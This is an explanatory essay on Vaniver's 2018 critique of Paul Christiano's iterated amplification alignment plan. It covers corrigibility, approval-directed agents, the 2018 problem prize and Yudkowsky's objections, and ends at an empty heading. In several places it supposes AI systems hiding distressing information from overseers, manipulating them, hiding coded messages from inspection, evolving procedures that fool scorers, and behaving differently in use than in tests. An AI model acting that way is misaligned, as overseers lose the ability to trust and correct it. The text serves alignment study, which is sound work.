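# Vaniver's "My confusions with Paul's Agenda" (2018) and the case against iterated amplification

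## What iterated amplification is, and why critics were invited in 2018

Iterated amplification is a proposal for building AI systems that are more capable than people and still do what people want. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it in the 2010s as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI try to do what its users want. Much of the argument about it took place on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Iterated Amplification* page summarizes the idea as starting with a weak AI that is aligned, then using each AI to build a slightly smarter one that is still aligned. On 20 April 2018 a LessWrong writer called Vaniver published "My confusions with Paul's Agenda", a short post of doubts about the plan. Six weeks earlier, Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that the plan was doomed.

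### The loop

An AI trained to imitate people is fairly safe, since it does roughly what a person would have done, but it stays at roughly human level. Training an AI to maximize a score can take it far beyond that level. However, nobody knows how to write a score that captures everything people care about, and a powerful system that pursues a nearly right score may do great harm. Christiano proposes keeping something close to imitation while making what the AI imitates more capable.

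The loop starts with a human, H, and a weak AI, A[0], which has learned to do small tasks about as well as H would. In the amplification step, H takes on a task that is too large for A[0], splits it, hands the pieces to many copies of A[0] and combines what comes back. This team, written Amplify(H, A[0]), is slow and expensive, but it does better than H or A[0] alone. In the distillation step, engineers train a new AI, A[1], to reproduce quickly what the whole team does. H then works with copies of A[1] on harder tasks, and so on:

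A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The human takes part in every round. Whoever's judgement trains the new AI, whether H alone or H with assistants, is the overseer.

OpenAI compares the process to the training of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program. That program used its network's predictions to guide a slow search through possible moves, and its designers repeatedly trained the network to predict the search's result. The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero had a training signal from the start, but iterated amplification has to build its own signal as it goes, from small tasks up to large ones.

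Each round has to preserve both capability and alignment. To preserve capability, the team must outperform the AI it is made of, and the new AI must keep most of the gain. For the process to continue without a ceiling, at least some people must also be able to keep finding good uses for ever stronger assistants. To preserve alignment, neither the team nor the AI trained on it may start working towards something H did not want, because that AI becomes the assistant in the next round and any faults it has carry over. The case for safety is therefore an induction, which can fail if a single round goes wrong.

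Christiano also wanted the result to compete with ordinary training. If the safe method were much weaker or more expensive than the unsafe one, developers under pressure from rivals would use the unsafe one. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) set the long-term goal of finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well. At the time, he was trying to match two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards: one that learns without a model of its surroundings, and one that plans ahead as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, does. He wanted the extra cost of alignment to shrink towards zero, as a share of the total, as the AI becomes more complex. A constant overhead of one or ten times the cost of the unaligned AI would have made him pessimistic, and he would have counted an overhead that grew faster than that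 cost as doom.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William_S (2018) warned readers that Christiano was promising only an agent about as capable as some known unaligned algorithm. Such an agent might still misread a command or take a catastrophic action by mistake.

### Golf balls in a Boeing 737

The puzzle of how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737, which Vaniver (2019) mentions in *Vaniver's View on Factored Cognition*, shows how a task can be split into small pieces. Suppose each worker has ten minutes and may pass down five subquestions. The worker at the top asks how long the inside of the plane is, how wide it is, what share of it the seats and fittings take up, how large a golf ball is, and what share of a space loosely poured balls fill. The worker who looks up the width doesn't need to know that the original question is about golf balls. Suppose the answers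 are 30 metres, 3.5 metres, a tenth, 41 cubic centimetres and 64 per cent. If the interior is a simple tube, it holds about 290 cubic metres, or 260 without the seats, which is enough for roughly four million balls.

Any of the five workers can split their question again. The worker estimating the seats might ask how many rows there are, how many seats are in a row and how bulky a seat is. If every worker above the bottom level passes down five subquestions, four levels of splitting take 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 workers. At ten minutes each, that comes to about 130 hours of work, or more than three working weeks, though nobody spends more than ten minutes on the problem. The golf ball question doesn't need that much work, but the hope is that a hard research question could be answered the same way.

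With the loop, nobody has to hire 781 people for every question. If A[0] can stand in for one worker with ten minutes, then H and five copies of A[0] do the work of 6. A[1] is trained to do the work of 6 by itself, so H and five copies of A[1] do the work of 31. The next two rounds reach 156 and 781, and in each the human spends ten minutes per question. These figures depend on the strong assumption that distillation loses nothing.

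Factored cognition is the general name for solving a large problem by splitting it into small questions, each given to a worker who sees little of the whole. Ought, a non-profit, set out to test the idea with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition* presents a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of which also has 15 minutes. If every copy has a hundred assistants of its own, the group exceeds ten thousand. Ought left what such a group could and could not do as a question for experiment.

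HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal case, in which a human answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as the same human would if they had the same machine. Christiano considered it the best precise definition then available of a person's enlightened judgement. Critics can use it to ask what the loop could achieve if every round of training went perfectly.

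### Corrigibility

Christiano proposed that each round of the induction preserve corrigibility, which tolerates more error than an exact match with H's values. Preserving H's exact values would look hopeless, since each round would copy them slightly wrong and the errors would accumulate. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes an AI as corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built the right AI and fix their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, helps them make better decisions, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Earlier writers had often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as letting people press the off switch.

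The argument for aiming at this property depends on what an AI would want its successors to value. By default, an AI with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's values will want its successors to have the distorted version too, so the distortion persists or gets worse. A corrigible AI wants its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, as long as it also knows that the overseer would like the rough picture to improve. Many different starting points therefore lead to the same good outcome, and Christiano called this region a "broad basin of attraction". The essay compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. The aims of the growing team may drift during amplification, but the team keeps trying to correct the drift as long as it is too small to destroy corrigibility.

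Christiano thought an AI could learn corrigibility fairly easily, because it takes no deep knowledge of people to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept to AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was much warier. He argued that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways once it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle for it to re-examine.

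Neither of them had a formal definition to argue from, and Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists and would matter for analyzing AI systems. The argument also set aside what happens when an AI meets situations unlike those in its training. Armstrong (2018) went further in *The limits of corrigibility*, arguing that the strong version of the idea makes no sense without a full understanding of human values and is unnecessary once we have one. Christiano kept the concept but conceded that "it has definitely not been pinned down yet" and that no known training method would ensure it, which is a large gap because the plan's safety depends on corrigibility.

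### The prize

Christiano announced the prize on 8 March 2018. Anyone could enter by posting a link in the comments by 20 April, and older work was eligible. Christiano would divide at least $10,000 among one to three favourites and did not promise that the choice would be defensible. The contest was openly unfair in another way, since Christiano had not yet explained the ideas clearly, which made them hard to refute.

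A list of possible problems would not win. Christiano knew of plenty already, and wanted arguments that took a problem, tried the natural repairs and showed that they fail too. Strange assumptions and hostile scenarios were welcome, because the aim was a method that works under very pessimistic conditions. The announcement named the obstacles that Christiano thought might "totally kill" the approach:

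- Some important thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human whole, and yet impossible to split safely. Security amplification, which means making a system of workers harder to corrupt than the workers themselves, might also be impossible.
- Amplification may fail to get around the fundamental problems that MIRI studies, and may need a much deeper understanding of how effective thinking works.
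- Some errors, or some harmful optimisation, may grow with amplification and resist control.
- Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn, less robust to error than Christiano was counting on, or lost in amplification.
- Guarantees for the worst case may be out of reach. Christiano was willing to grant that inner optimisers, processes that arise inside a trained system and pursue an aim nobody chose, would be catastrophic if nobody could train robust models.
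- Even if amplification works well, the overseer may be unable to judge what the AI is doing, above all whether it is catastrophic.

The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, and for the discussion around it. The post starts with the example of translation. A good translator knows far more than they can explain, and can use that knowledge only when they see the whole sentence. Being helpful to someone while keeping them in control may draw on similar knowledge that people can't fully explain, about what people are like and how to weigh a request against its likely purpose. If so, workers who see only fragments would take requests too literally without noticing. Larger fragments would let workers use this knowledge, but would also give a malicious input more room to corrupt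 them. Wei Dai concluded that there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

eric_langlois received $3,000 for a comment on security amplification. Christiano had suggested a scheme, meta-execution, in which workers divide up even the reading of a question, so that nobody sees enough of a malicious input to be led astray by it. The comment points out that such a system is probably Turing complete, meaning that with the right input it could run any program at all. Computer security has a close parallel in return-oriented programming, where an attacker who cannot change a program's code makes existing fragments of it run in a chosen order, and often gains the power to compute anything. In the same way every worker might behave properly while the whole carries out an attacker's instructions. William Saunders contributed a further twist: workers who see very little may also be worse at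 spotting the attack. Christiano described the argument as an "intuition pump", which seems right. It makes the attack easy to imagine without showing that anyone could find the input that sets it off.

The remaining $2,000 went to William_S for a post pointing out that people were picturing two different overseers. In the first version, a person spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads whatever fits into that time. In the second, which Christiano thought more likely to stay secure, the person may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those sizes correspond to phrases of about two and seven words. With so few inputs, a lookup table could replace the human, so anyone who doubts that a huge tree of lookup tables could do some task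 should doubt that the second version could do it. William_S suspected that readers found the first version plausible and then applied Christiano's confidence in the second version to it. Writing the post made William_S more nervous about the plan.

Vaniver's post appeared on the prize's closing day and linked to the announcement. It received one comment on LessWrong. The three winners had all written about what happens when workers see only small pieces of a task, while Vaniver wrote mostly about approval-directed agents, AIs that take whatever action they expect their overseer would rate highest after long consideration. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, treats that idea as a separate foundation of Christiano's programme and the part that may be worth keeping.

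## The 2018 post: doubts about agents guided by human approval

*My confusions with Paul's Agenda* (2018) starts with doubts about approval-directed agents, because that was the proposal Vaniver felt surest of understanding. It then applies similar doubts to iterated amplification. Vaniver did not claim that Christiano's plan was doomed, and wasn't sure that any of the objections were new.

### Hugh and Arthur

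The proposal comes from Christiano's *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital about a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

Arthur's choice = the action a that maximizes E[R(a)]

Here R(a) is the rating Hugh would give, say from 0 to 1, and E is Arthur's expectation, since Arthur can't be certain of that rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once.

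A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, whereas Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, which may be worse. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Hugh and itself, so the weaker of the two limits how well it plays.

Hugh also has to rate sensibly. Suppose Arthur must choose between a bridge and a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Christiano would have Hugh give risky behaviour lower ratings, and also make the ratings reflect how bad each outcome would be. If Hugh rated a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge would have collapsed, Arthur would take the detour, because the bridge's expected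 rating would still be 0.99.

Christiano thought this safer than giving an AI a goal, mainly because mistakes would do less damage. An AI with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, and people soon notice. A goal-directed AI may also never repair a bad goal or a bad way of making decisions, while Arthur will change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve. Hugh also has to judge only the next action, which is far easier than judging the whole future a goal might bring about.

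The argument is weaker when Hugh is confidently wrong. He may rate a harmful action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an AI that searches for high ratings may find that action. Christiano's remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, and Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool him. Arthur can't choose every step this way, since predicting Hugh's approval also takes computation. At the lowest level, Arthur follows code and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour.

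### A plane ticket to Austin

Vaniver's example is a request to buy a plane ticket for a trip to Austin. The agent decides how much computing to use based on what the user would approve of, and makes every later choice the same way. If it angrily tweets at airlines to get a discount, training failed both in the part that sent the tweets and in the part that decides how the agent explores. Vaniver thought the exploration part mattered most. If people trained it well while the stakes were small, the agent might learn new domains with few or no catastrophes.

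Vaniver also granted that the proposal had an advantage in dealing with inner optimisers. An agent looking for fares might launch a web crawler, and the overseer's approval would govern the crawler too. Since no overseer would approve of a crawler with its own aims, Vaniver thought it worth investigating whether oversight at every level could be the system's primary goal.

But an agent that maximizes approval still picks whichever action scores highest, which is what makes goal-directed systems dangerous. The reply is that the agent wouldn't maximize ruthlessly because the overseer would disapprove. Vaniver wanted to know what mathematics it would use instead, because without an answer the design may end up maximizing anyway. This seems a fair complaint. Christiano listed three main concerns about the proposal, and thought the most important was whether anyone could realistically build an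 intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

Vaniver's main argument concerns the size of a conscience, which the post defines as the human cost function for particular actions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A conscience is big, partly because whether an action is acceptable can depend on subtle or distant considerations.
2. An approval-directed agent has to apply that conscience to small decisions in all its parts, and the right small decision often depends on high-level considerations.
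3. If every decision consults the full, human-sized conscience, the agent is too slow or expensive to compete with other systems.
4. If decisions consult cheaper approximations, the approximations will miss some of those considerations, and the agent will make predictable errors.

For example, how often the crawler should query a small airline's website depends on whether the traffic might knock the site offline for other customers. The query rate looks like a technical setting, so a predictor that uses little compute and was trained on ordinary settings could easily miss that risk.

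Christiano's proposal partly addresses this problem. In high-stakes cases, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur is confident of the answer. Approximations that use few resources could then handle routine decisions. But something still has to recognize the high-stakes cases, and that takes some of the judgement the approximations lack.

In the 2019 follow-up, Vaniver corrected the first premise, arguing that a conscience is larger than one human because moral reasoning depends on accumulated culture. This makes the third step worse for Christiano, since even if an agent could consult one whole person about every decision, that might not be enough.

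Vaniver also doubts that people can judge changes to the agent itself. Suppose the agent expects the user to approve a change to how it picks candidate actions, and asks for a yes or no. The user may be unable to foresee what such a low-level change would do, yet trust their own judgement. Refusing all such changes would be more robust, but the agent would fall behind its competitors and couldn't improve in the way that amplification needs. Christiano argues that overseer and agent can grow together, which assumes that simple overseers will recognize appropriate improvements. Vaniver's example suggests that this requirement, which Christiano presents as small, is a large one.

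### From approval to amplification

Vaniver saw the same weakness in the induction behind iterated amplification. He doubted that anyone can know each small step is good, or that the process can recover from a mistake. For instance, an early assistant might learn from its overseer's reactions to its reports that distressing information is unwelcome, and start hiding it. If every later AI inherits that habit through distillation, the whole system may have a permanent blind spot about its own thinking.

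The loop also contains nothing that would make the system more aligned over time. Vaniver compared distillation to lossy compression, which at best preserves what was there. The overseer and assistants could try to check whether the current AI is aligned, but Vaniver found this unsatisfying because the plan doesn't explain how to check, and the assistants may have the same fault they are looking for.

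Vaniver traced much of this pessimism to doubts about Christiano's broad basin of corrigibility. Vaniver suspected that a partly corrigible AI would want a less corrigible successor, so corrigibility would be lost like a ball rolling off a hilltop. Such an AI may obey rules that let people modify it without understanding their purpose, like a rules lawyer who follows the wording and looks for the nearest thing the rules don't forbid. It won't help people train a successor in the true spirit of corrigibility, because an AI that had that spirit as a target would already be corrigible.

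Vaniver concluded that an AI that passes 90% of its alignment tests is probably not aligned, and that the tests people can write probably resemble the ones they know how to make an AI pass. A partly corrigible AI that people think might be fully corrigible could therefore be more dangerous than a plainly incorrigible one, which they would know not to run.

Part of the disagreement depends on who does the correcting. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstraction of engineers testing a design, understanding its problems and fixing them. A corrigible AI lacks the usual incentive to interfere with this process. On this account, people can supply the understanding that a partly corrigible AI lacks, which weakens Vaniver's argument. The argument regains some force in iterated amplification, where AI assistants do more and more of the overseer's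 work. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which sets out reasons for MIRI's pessimism, adds that training may produce only brittle proxies for corrigibility, which would look good in training but point in badly wrong directions once the AI became more powerful. Neither side had an experiment to settle whether the basin is broad in the directions that training moves an AI.

The post's last question is how small an aligned agent can be. If "aligned" means only that an AI isn't wilfully disobedient, a very small agent might qualify. Vaniver had in mind an agent that people could trust with more power than they have themselves, and wasn't sure that even a human-sized mind was big enough. Vaniver would have been much more optimistic if many small steps, without large jumps of insight, could produce an AI wise enough to trust with that power.

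### An overseer that grows

Christiano proposes to overcome the limits of one person by making the overseer stronger along with the agent. Because Hugh's rating is hypothetical, Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had powerful computers, hindsight or many assistants. Hugh can also rate smaller steps, such as how a chess program explores possible moves, instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, and each reflects what Hugh would conclude after long thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can then advise Hugh as he rates, help define a better overseer, or oversee its own more powerful successor.

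The larger-than-human conscience that Vaniver wanted makes this growth more necessary, but it is hard to decide how far to take it. Christiano warned that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, or even convince him that he was living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions seemed safer and easier to predict. But that gives Hugh little time to draw on the accumulated moral thought that Vaniver considered necessary. Assistants could help him draw on more of it, if he can tell when their advice is good.

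In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski (2018) explained what approval-direction might fix and raised two difficulties it leaves open. The post is about wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward was for. An agent that tries to maximize its future reward has an incentive to do this. Designers can remove that incentive by having the agent score its plans with its current utility function, since a plan to rewrite the function would then score badly. But if the function measures how much a person likes the plan, the agent may still manipulate the person. Approval-direction applies the same trick to the person by scoring each action with their current judgement, and they wouldn't currently approve of being brainwashed.

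Demski's first difficulty is how to trust the learned model of human judgement that does the scoring. In 2026, Byrnes explained why a human can't score the plans directly. One person going about their day considers several plans a second, and Byrnes expected a useful amount of AI labour to need billions or trillions of evaluations. Many of the plans would also be in a form that no human can read. A learned model therefore has to do the scoring, and its judgements may differ from those of the person it imitates.

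Giving Hugh assistants doesn't remove this difficulty. Together they can check the stand-in more thoroughly than Hugh could alone, but the assistants are stand-ins too, and their errors may go unnoticed for the same reasons. Christiano warned that an agent that maximizes reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution did not make people reliably maximize their number of offspring. He was discussing agents found by blind search, and at first thought it would be hard to produce approval-directed agents this way at all. He later changed his mind about that and made this kind of training his main priority, so the possibility that agents would behave differently in use than in tests remained a problem to solve.

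The second difficulty, in Demski's version, is how approval-directed agents can compete with systems that plan ahead. Christiano's agents take the future into account because Hugh is supposed to give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences, but this makes them depend on his foresight. Byrnes restated the problem in terms of knowledge. An AI inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider exploring something like "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, and a model of its present supervisor would give it no way to judge whether that was sensible.

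A growing overseer has a better chance here, because assistants could explain the new concept in terms of older ones until Hugh understood it well enough to judge it. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed a similar approach, rewarding the AI when a simulated human understands its explanations well enough to rerun the experiments. The commenter argued that the AI didn't start with the concept either, so it must have built it from simpler ones or made up nonsense. It is unclear whether the explanation can always be split into pieces that a person can follow, and Vaniver suspected that big thoughts need big contexts.

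### Human pride as a model

Byrnes thinks iterated amplification won't produce AI powerful enough to matter much for superintelligence, partly because imitation can't teach a system how to keep learning. The same commenter disagreed, pointing out that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. They thought the older arguments against iterated amplification might therefore prove too much, or might show only that it wouldn't lead to an *aligned* superintelligence.

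Byrnes thinks approval-direction can work without the loop, because people already do something like it when they act out of pride. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex comes to take pride in being honest, and feels a small burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself that way. Byrnes hypothesizes that this comes from an innate drive in the brain, "Approval Reward".

Alex wants the real Hugh's approval, and he could eventually get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad now, and Alex tends to drop it. The imagined Hugh scores Alex's plans as the learned overseer would in an approval-directed AI. Byrnes hopes that something similar could work in an AI modeled on the human brain. Honesty in this example stands for a broader set of traits, such as loyalty and forthrightness.

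The example shows that a general intelligence can work this way at least some of the time. Byrnes acknowledges that this is no guarantee, since Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives outweigh his pride. Byrnes also admits he has no plan for turning the idea into safe AI and no answer yet to Demski's two difficulties.

One commenter asked what feedback would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. The commenter also doubted that pride helps where work is hard to judge. People in philosophy and long-term strategy seem to want the approval of real colleagues, and perhaps brilliant people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao chose mathematics because others can check it. The commenter argued that if humans haven't solved the problem of winning approval for work that others can't evaluate, they are poor evidence that an AI could. The commenter added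 that some people may do good only because their intelligence is limited, and that a developer could copy a safe AI's design and remove that limit.

Byrnes replied that the post made a narrower point. A string theorist might be guided by the imagined approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could ever have evaluated string theory. Most people's usual behavior matters little for this purpose. If a few people sometimes keep to a virtue even when those they love will despise them for it, then brains can produce such motives and researchers can study how. Byrnes compared this to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

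This reply eases the second difficulty by giving the imagined overseer less to do. A cartoon character can disapprove of a theorist faking results without understanding the theory, but it can't object to a harm that only someone who understood the theory would see. With a powerful AI, those harms may matter most. The reply also doesn't provide the missing feedback, so Demski's first difficulty stands. The commenter who had mentioned GPT-5.4 Pro had a related worry. They said that people take their sense of approval from a whole group, and that a large population of AI agents might learn to seek approval from one another and drift away from our values.

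### Vaniver's verdict in 2019

Sixteen months after the post, Vaniver still held mostly the same opinions about approval-directed agents but thought they mattered less to Christiano's plan. Vaniver had understood the plan as chaining small aligned parts into a large aligned whole, and now believed this was a misreading of how the plan was meant to be safe. Vaniver decided that the objections were correct but applied to "the thing I was hallucinating Paul meant".

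## Whether a system built from safe parts is itself safe

Vaniver and Eliezer Yudkowsky both attacked the idea that safe parts add up to a safe whole. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues against it at length. He wrote it in March 2018 and published it in May, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree that good parts aren't enough, and wanted to know what further assumption the plan relied on.

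### Good workers in a bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks only English sitting in a room and following written rules for handling slips of paper, so that the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. The person's own taste in food therefore can't influence a restaurant order, because they don't know that anyone is ordering.

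Yudkowsky thought a large amplified team would be in the same position. He had asked Christiano what such a team would look like, and Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around other workers' phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Suppose its workers have only just learned algebra, and together they invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. No worker can tell whether the team is using the method for good or for harm. Letting workers break the rules when their conscience objects doesn't help, because they can't tell when there is something to object to.

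Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on good parts making a good whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because of "specific optimization pressures", meaning that a process inside it searches hard for results and selects harmful ones. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such a process, and repeat.

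This supplies the narrower assumption Yudkowsky had asked for but doesn't show that it holds. A large enough team might run something like a genetic algorithm that selects for whatever its workers approve of, and Yudkowsky expected such a process to end up manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents "can implement unaligned optimization", and that this would leave the original problem unsolved. He thought their real disagreement was over whether people can split up hard thinking without resorting to such a search, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

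H can easily start a search without meaning to. In the thread under *Prize for probable problems*, eric_langlois pointed out that H might ask one assistant what an action would lead to, ask another how good that outcome is, and then repeat both questions for other actions. If H overrates some kinds of outcome, this procedure will tend to find them.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's critique objected that there is always pressure towards misalignment, since even human employees have interests that differ from their employer's. Christiano answered that people come to a job with aims of their own, shaped by evolution, and that he hoped to remove such pressure but did not claim to have done so. He listed three ways it could return. Workers might deliberately run a dangerous search to stay competitive, ideas that are good at spreading might take over the team, and the imitated human might occasionally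 start to scheme. He was still struggling with all three, and granted that it was defensible to say his writing gave no real reason for optimism about them.

Another commenter noted that companies do things no single employee fully understands, yet are only moderately misaligned. The commenter attributed this to executives seeing the whole plan in outline and to small teams having limited power. This seems a good reason to think that an organisation's structure matters, but it is less reassuring when a team's work has gone beyond what the executives can follow even in outline.

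The parts may not be safe either. The plan interested Yudkowsky most because an exact imitation of a good person would have no hidden aims, which ordinary training can't guarantee. An engineer can test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but checking that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out a phone signal, is much harder. Yet an AI that could imitate a person exactly would probably have to be smarter than that person, and so already dangerous.

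Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible. He was counting on a smarter overseer that could see into the weaker AI's thinking, and on techniques for finding the rare situations where an AI would behave badly. He considered both hard, unsolved problems, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him the plan was doomed.

### The honesty criterion

Vaniver originally saw constantly cutting thought into short pieces as a security measure, because a mind that thinks freely for a long time might develop an inner optimiser. By 2019 Vaniver thought the real aim was closer to an "honesty criterion", under which each unit spends all its computation on answering the question it receives, and units send each other only plain English that the operator can read.

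A unit that has to find the width of a Boeing 737 is allowed to pass down subquestions, return a number or reply that it doesn't know, but not to spend half its time on a project of its own. It could in principle hide a coded message in its wording, but Vaniver expected training to discourage this. Training compares the system with humans, who would behave differently because they wouldn't decode the message, and that difference would lower the system's score.

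Honesty is an easier requirement for each unit to meet than alignment. A worker with ten minutes and one small question can answer honestly without knowing what is good for humanity. But Vaniver thought a useful system also has to invent new ways of thinking. Vaniver could see how honest units would stay safe while they followed known methods, but not how they could develop new ones without risking inner optimisers. Such an optimiser would form in the assembly of units, even if no single unit contained one.

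A reader asked whether this could happen without a higher unit triggering it. Vaniver imagined that a higher unit would trigger it, and gave the example of two trees of people. One tree carries out a particular search. The other searches over ways of searching. This may make it more capable, because it can improve itself, but may also allow an inner optimiser to arise.

Suppose the task is to find a cheap way to cool a building. The first tree lists designs and estimates their costs. In the second, some workers write procedures for finding designs, others carry out those procedures line by line, and others score the resulting designs and keep the procedures that did best. After thousands of rounds, the winning procedure might be a long one that is very good at finding designs the scorers overrate. The procedure as a whole would then be aimed at fooling the scorers, even though no single part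 of it was and every worker answered honestly and in English.

Christiano had answered a similar worry in reply to Yudkowsky's critique. He argued that an optimiser trying to subvert the system has to work out how to do it, and that this computation can be inspected. If a team can divide up the work of understanding the computation, it can check a procedure before trusting it. He expected each check to need only easier searches than the procedure performs, so the checking wouldn't be circular.

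One commenter in that discussion complained that this was "just passing the alignment buck". If every worker faithfully does their step, the safety of the result depends on the strategy for combining the steps, and finding a safe strategy may be as hard as the original problem. Vaniver reached much the same view in 2019, concluding that the plan depends heavily on the overseer's manual, or on how the people who supplied the training data had learned to work. Plain English makes inspection possible, but the inspectors still have to recognise an unsafe strategy when they read one.

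### Who grades the splitting

In some versions of the plan, the system first imitates people and then improves by asking itself whether an earlier split of a task was good. Vaniver saw this trick as one of the core reasons to think the approach could work, but also expected it to fail. People can find out how many golf balls fit in a 737, but it is much harder to find out which style of thinking gives the best estimates of such things.

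The system could try many styles of thinking and keep those that lead to correct answers, but there are enormously many styles and each trial takes a lot of computation. It also has to work out which of its many steps led to a correct answer. The alternative is to judge a style of thinking by using that same style, which Vaniver called rubber-stamping. If a system always leaves out the seats when it splits a question about a plane into subquestions, it will approve of splits that have no subquestion about seats.

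Changing one habit at a time may not work either, because a mixture of two coherent methods can be incoherent. A fair test of a new method would use it at every level of the tree. The worker at the top could send instructions down with each question, but workers who obey any advice that comes with a question are easy to attack. Building the method into a new agent avoids that problem but loses guarantees that relied on the system changing smoothly. Vaniver concluded that the system is "rolling the dice" at every major change in how it thinks. Its earlier versions may not understand the new one well enough to oversee it, and the new one would be using possibly corrupt reasoning to check itself.

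Yudkowsky made a related point about a Go program that, unlike AlphaGo, gets no signal of who won. He imagined a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and a second network trained to produce directly what the first reaches after 100 steps. He argued that repeating this won't produce ever better Go, because no outside signal corrects whatever the network settles on. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like, but he thought that was good enough. He expected people to converge on adequate answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

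Recent experiments on tasks without an answer key are not encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision, including training on easy problems in the hope that good behaviour carries over to hard ones. They tested these techniques on datasets built around three realistic difficulties. Ensembles and combinations of methods sometimes did better than the other techniques, but nothing they tried reliably did well on all three.

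### Errors over many rounds

If each round of training has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of no serious failure in n rounds is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for 10 rounds and 37% for 100, so the risk depends heavily on how many rounds are needed. In the idealised golf-ball arithmetic, where each round multiplies the work roughly fivefold, ten rounds would produce an AI that does the work of 12 million people. If distillation loses most of the gain each time, the same progress could take far more rounds.

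The loop can safely run indefinitely only if the risk of failure per round shrinks over time. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every round, the chance of never failing stays at about 98%. If it remains at 1%, a failure is eventually almost certain.

A commenter in the prize thread considered a system in which each AI must recognise questions outside its training and hand them to an earlier version. The commenter argued that if an AI is overconfident even once, its mistake may enter the next AI's training, and that nobody can train an AI in advance to recognise all such questions, because the later AIs that will ask them don't exist yet.

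Christiano thought the comment partly misdescribed the plan, in which an AI mostly breaks a strange question into simpler ones instead of handing it to a weaker predecessor. But he agreed that each round brings new kinds of questions, and that the plan needs a guarantee about questions nobody can yet sample. He considered this hard, though significantly easier than the full alignment problem.

He also narrowed what counts as a serious failure. An AI may guess wrongly about what its user wants, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing that would be irreversibly bad if the guess were wrong. He was optimistic that a smarter agent could recognise the truly bad mistakes and that an AI could learn never to make them, but he wrote that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme". The narrower definition should lower the failure rate, though nobody knew what the rate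 was under the broader one.

The simple calculation also leaves out errors that spread. Christiano's plan included a vote among several copies of an AI, which removes mistakes that most of the copies can spot. According to a later entry in the thread, a small error that none of them can see would survive the vote, appear in thousands of copies in the next round, and pass through distillation in many different forms. Corrigibility might then drift a little further each round without the votes revealing it, because the copies would still agree with one another.

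### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

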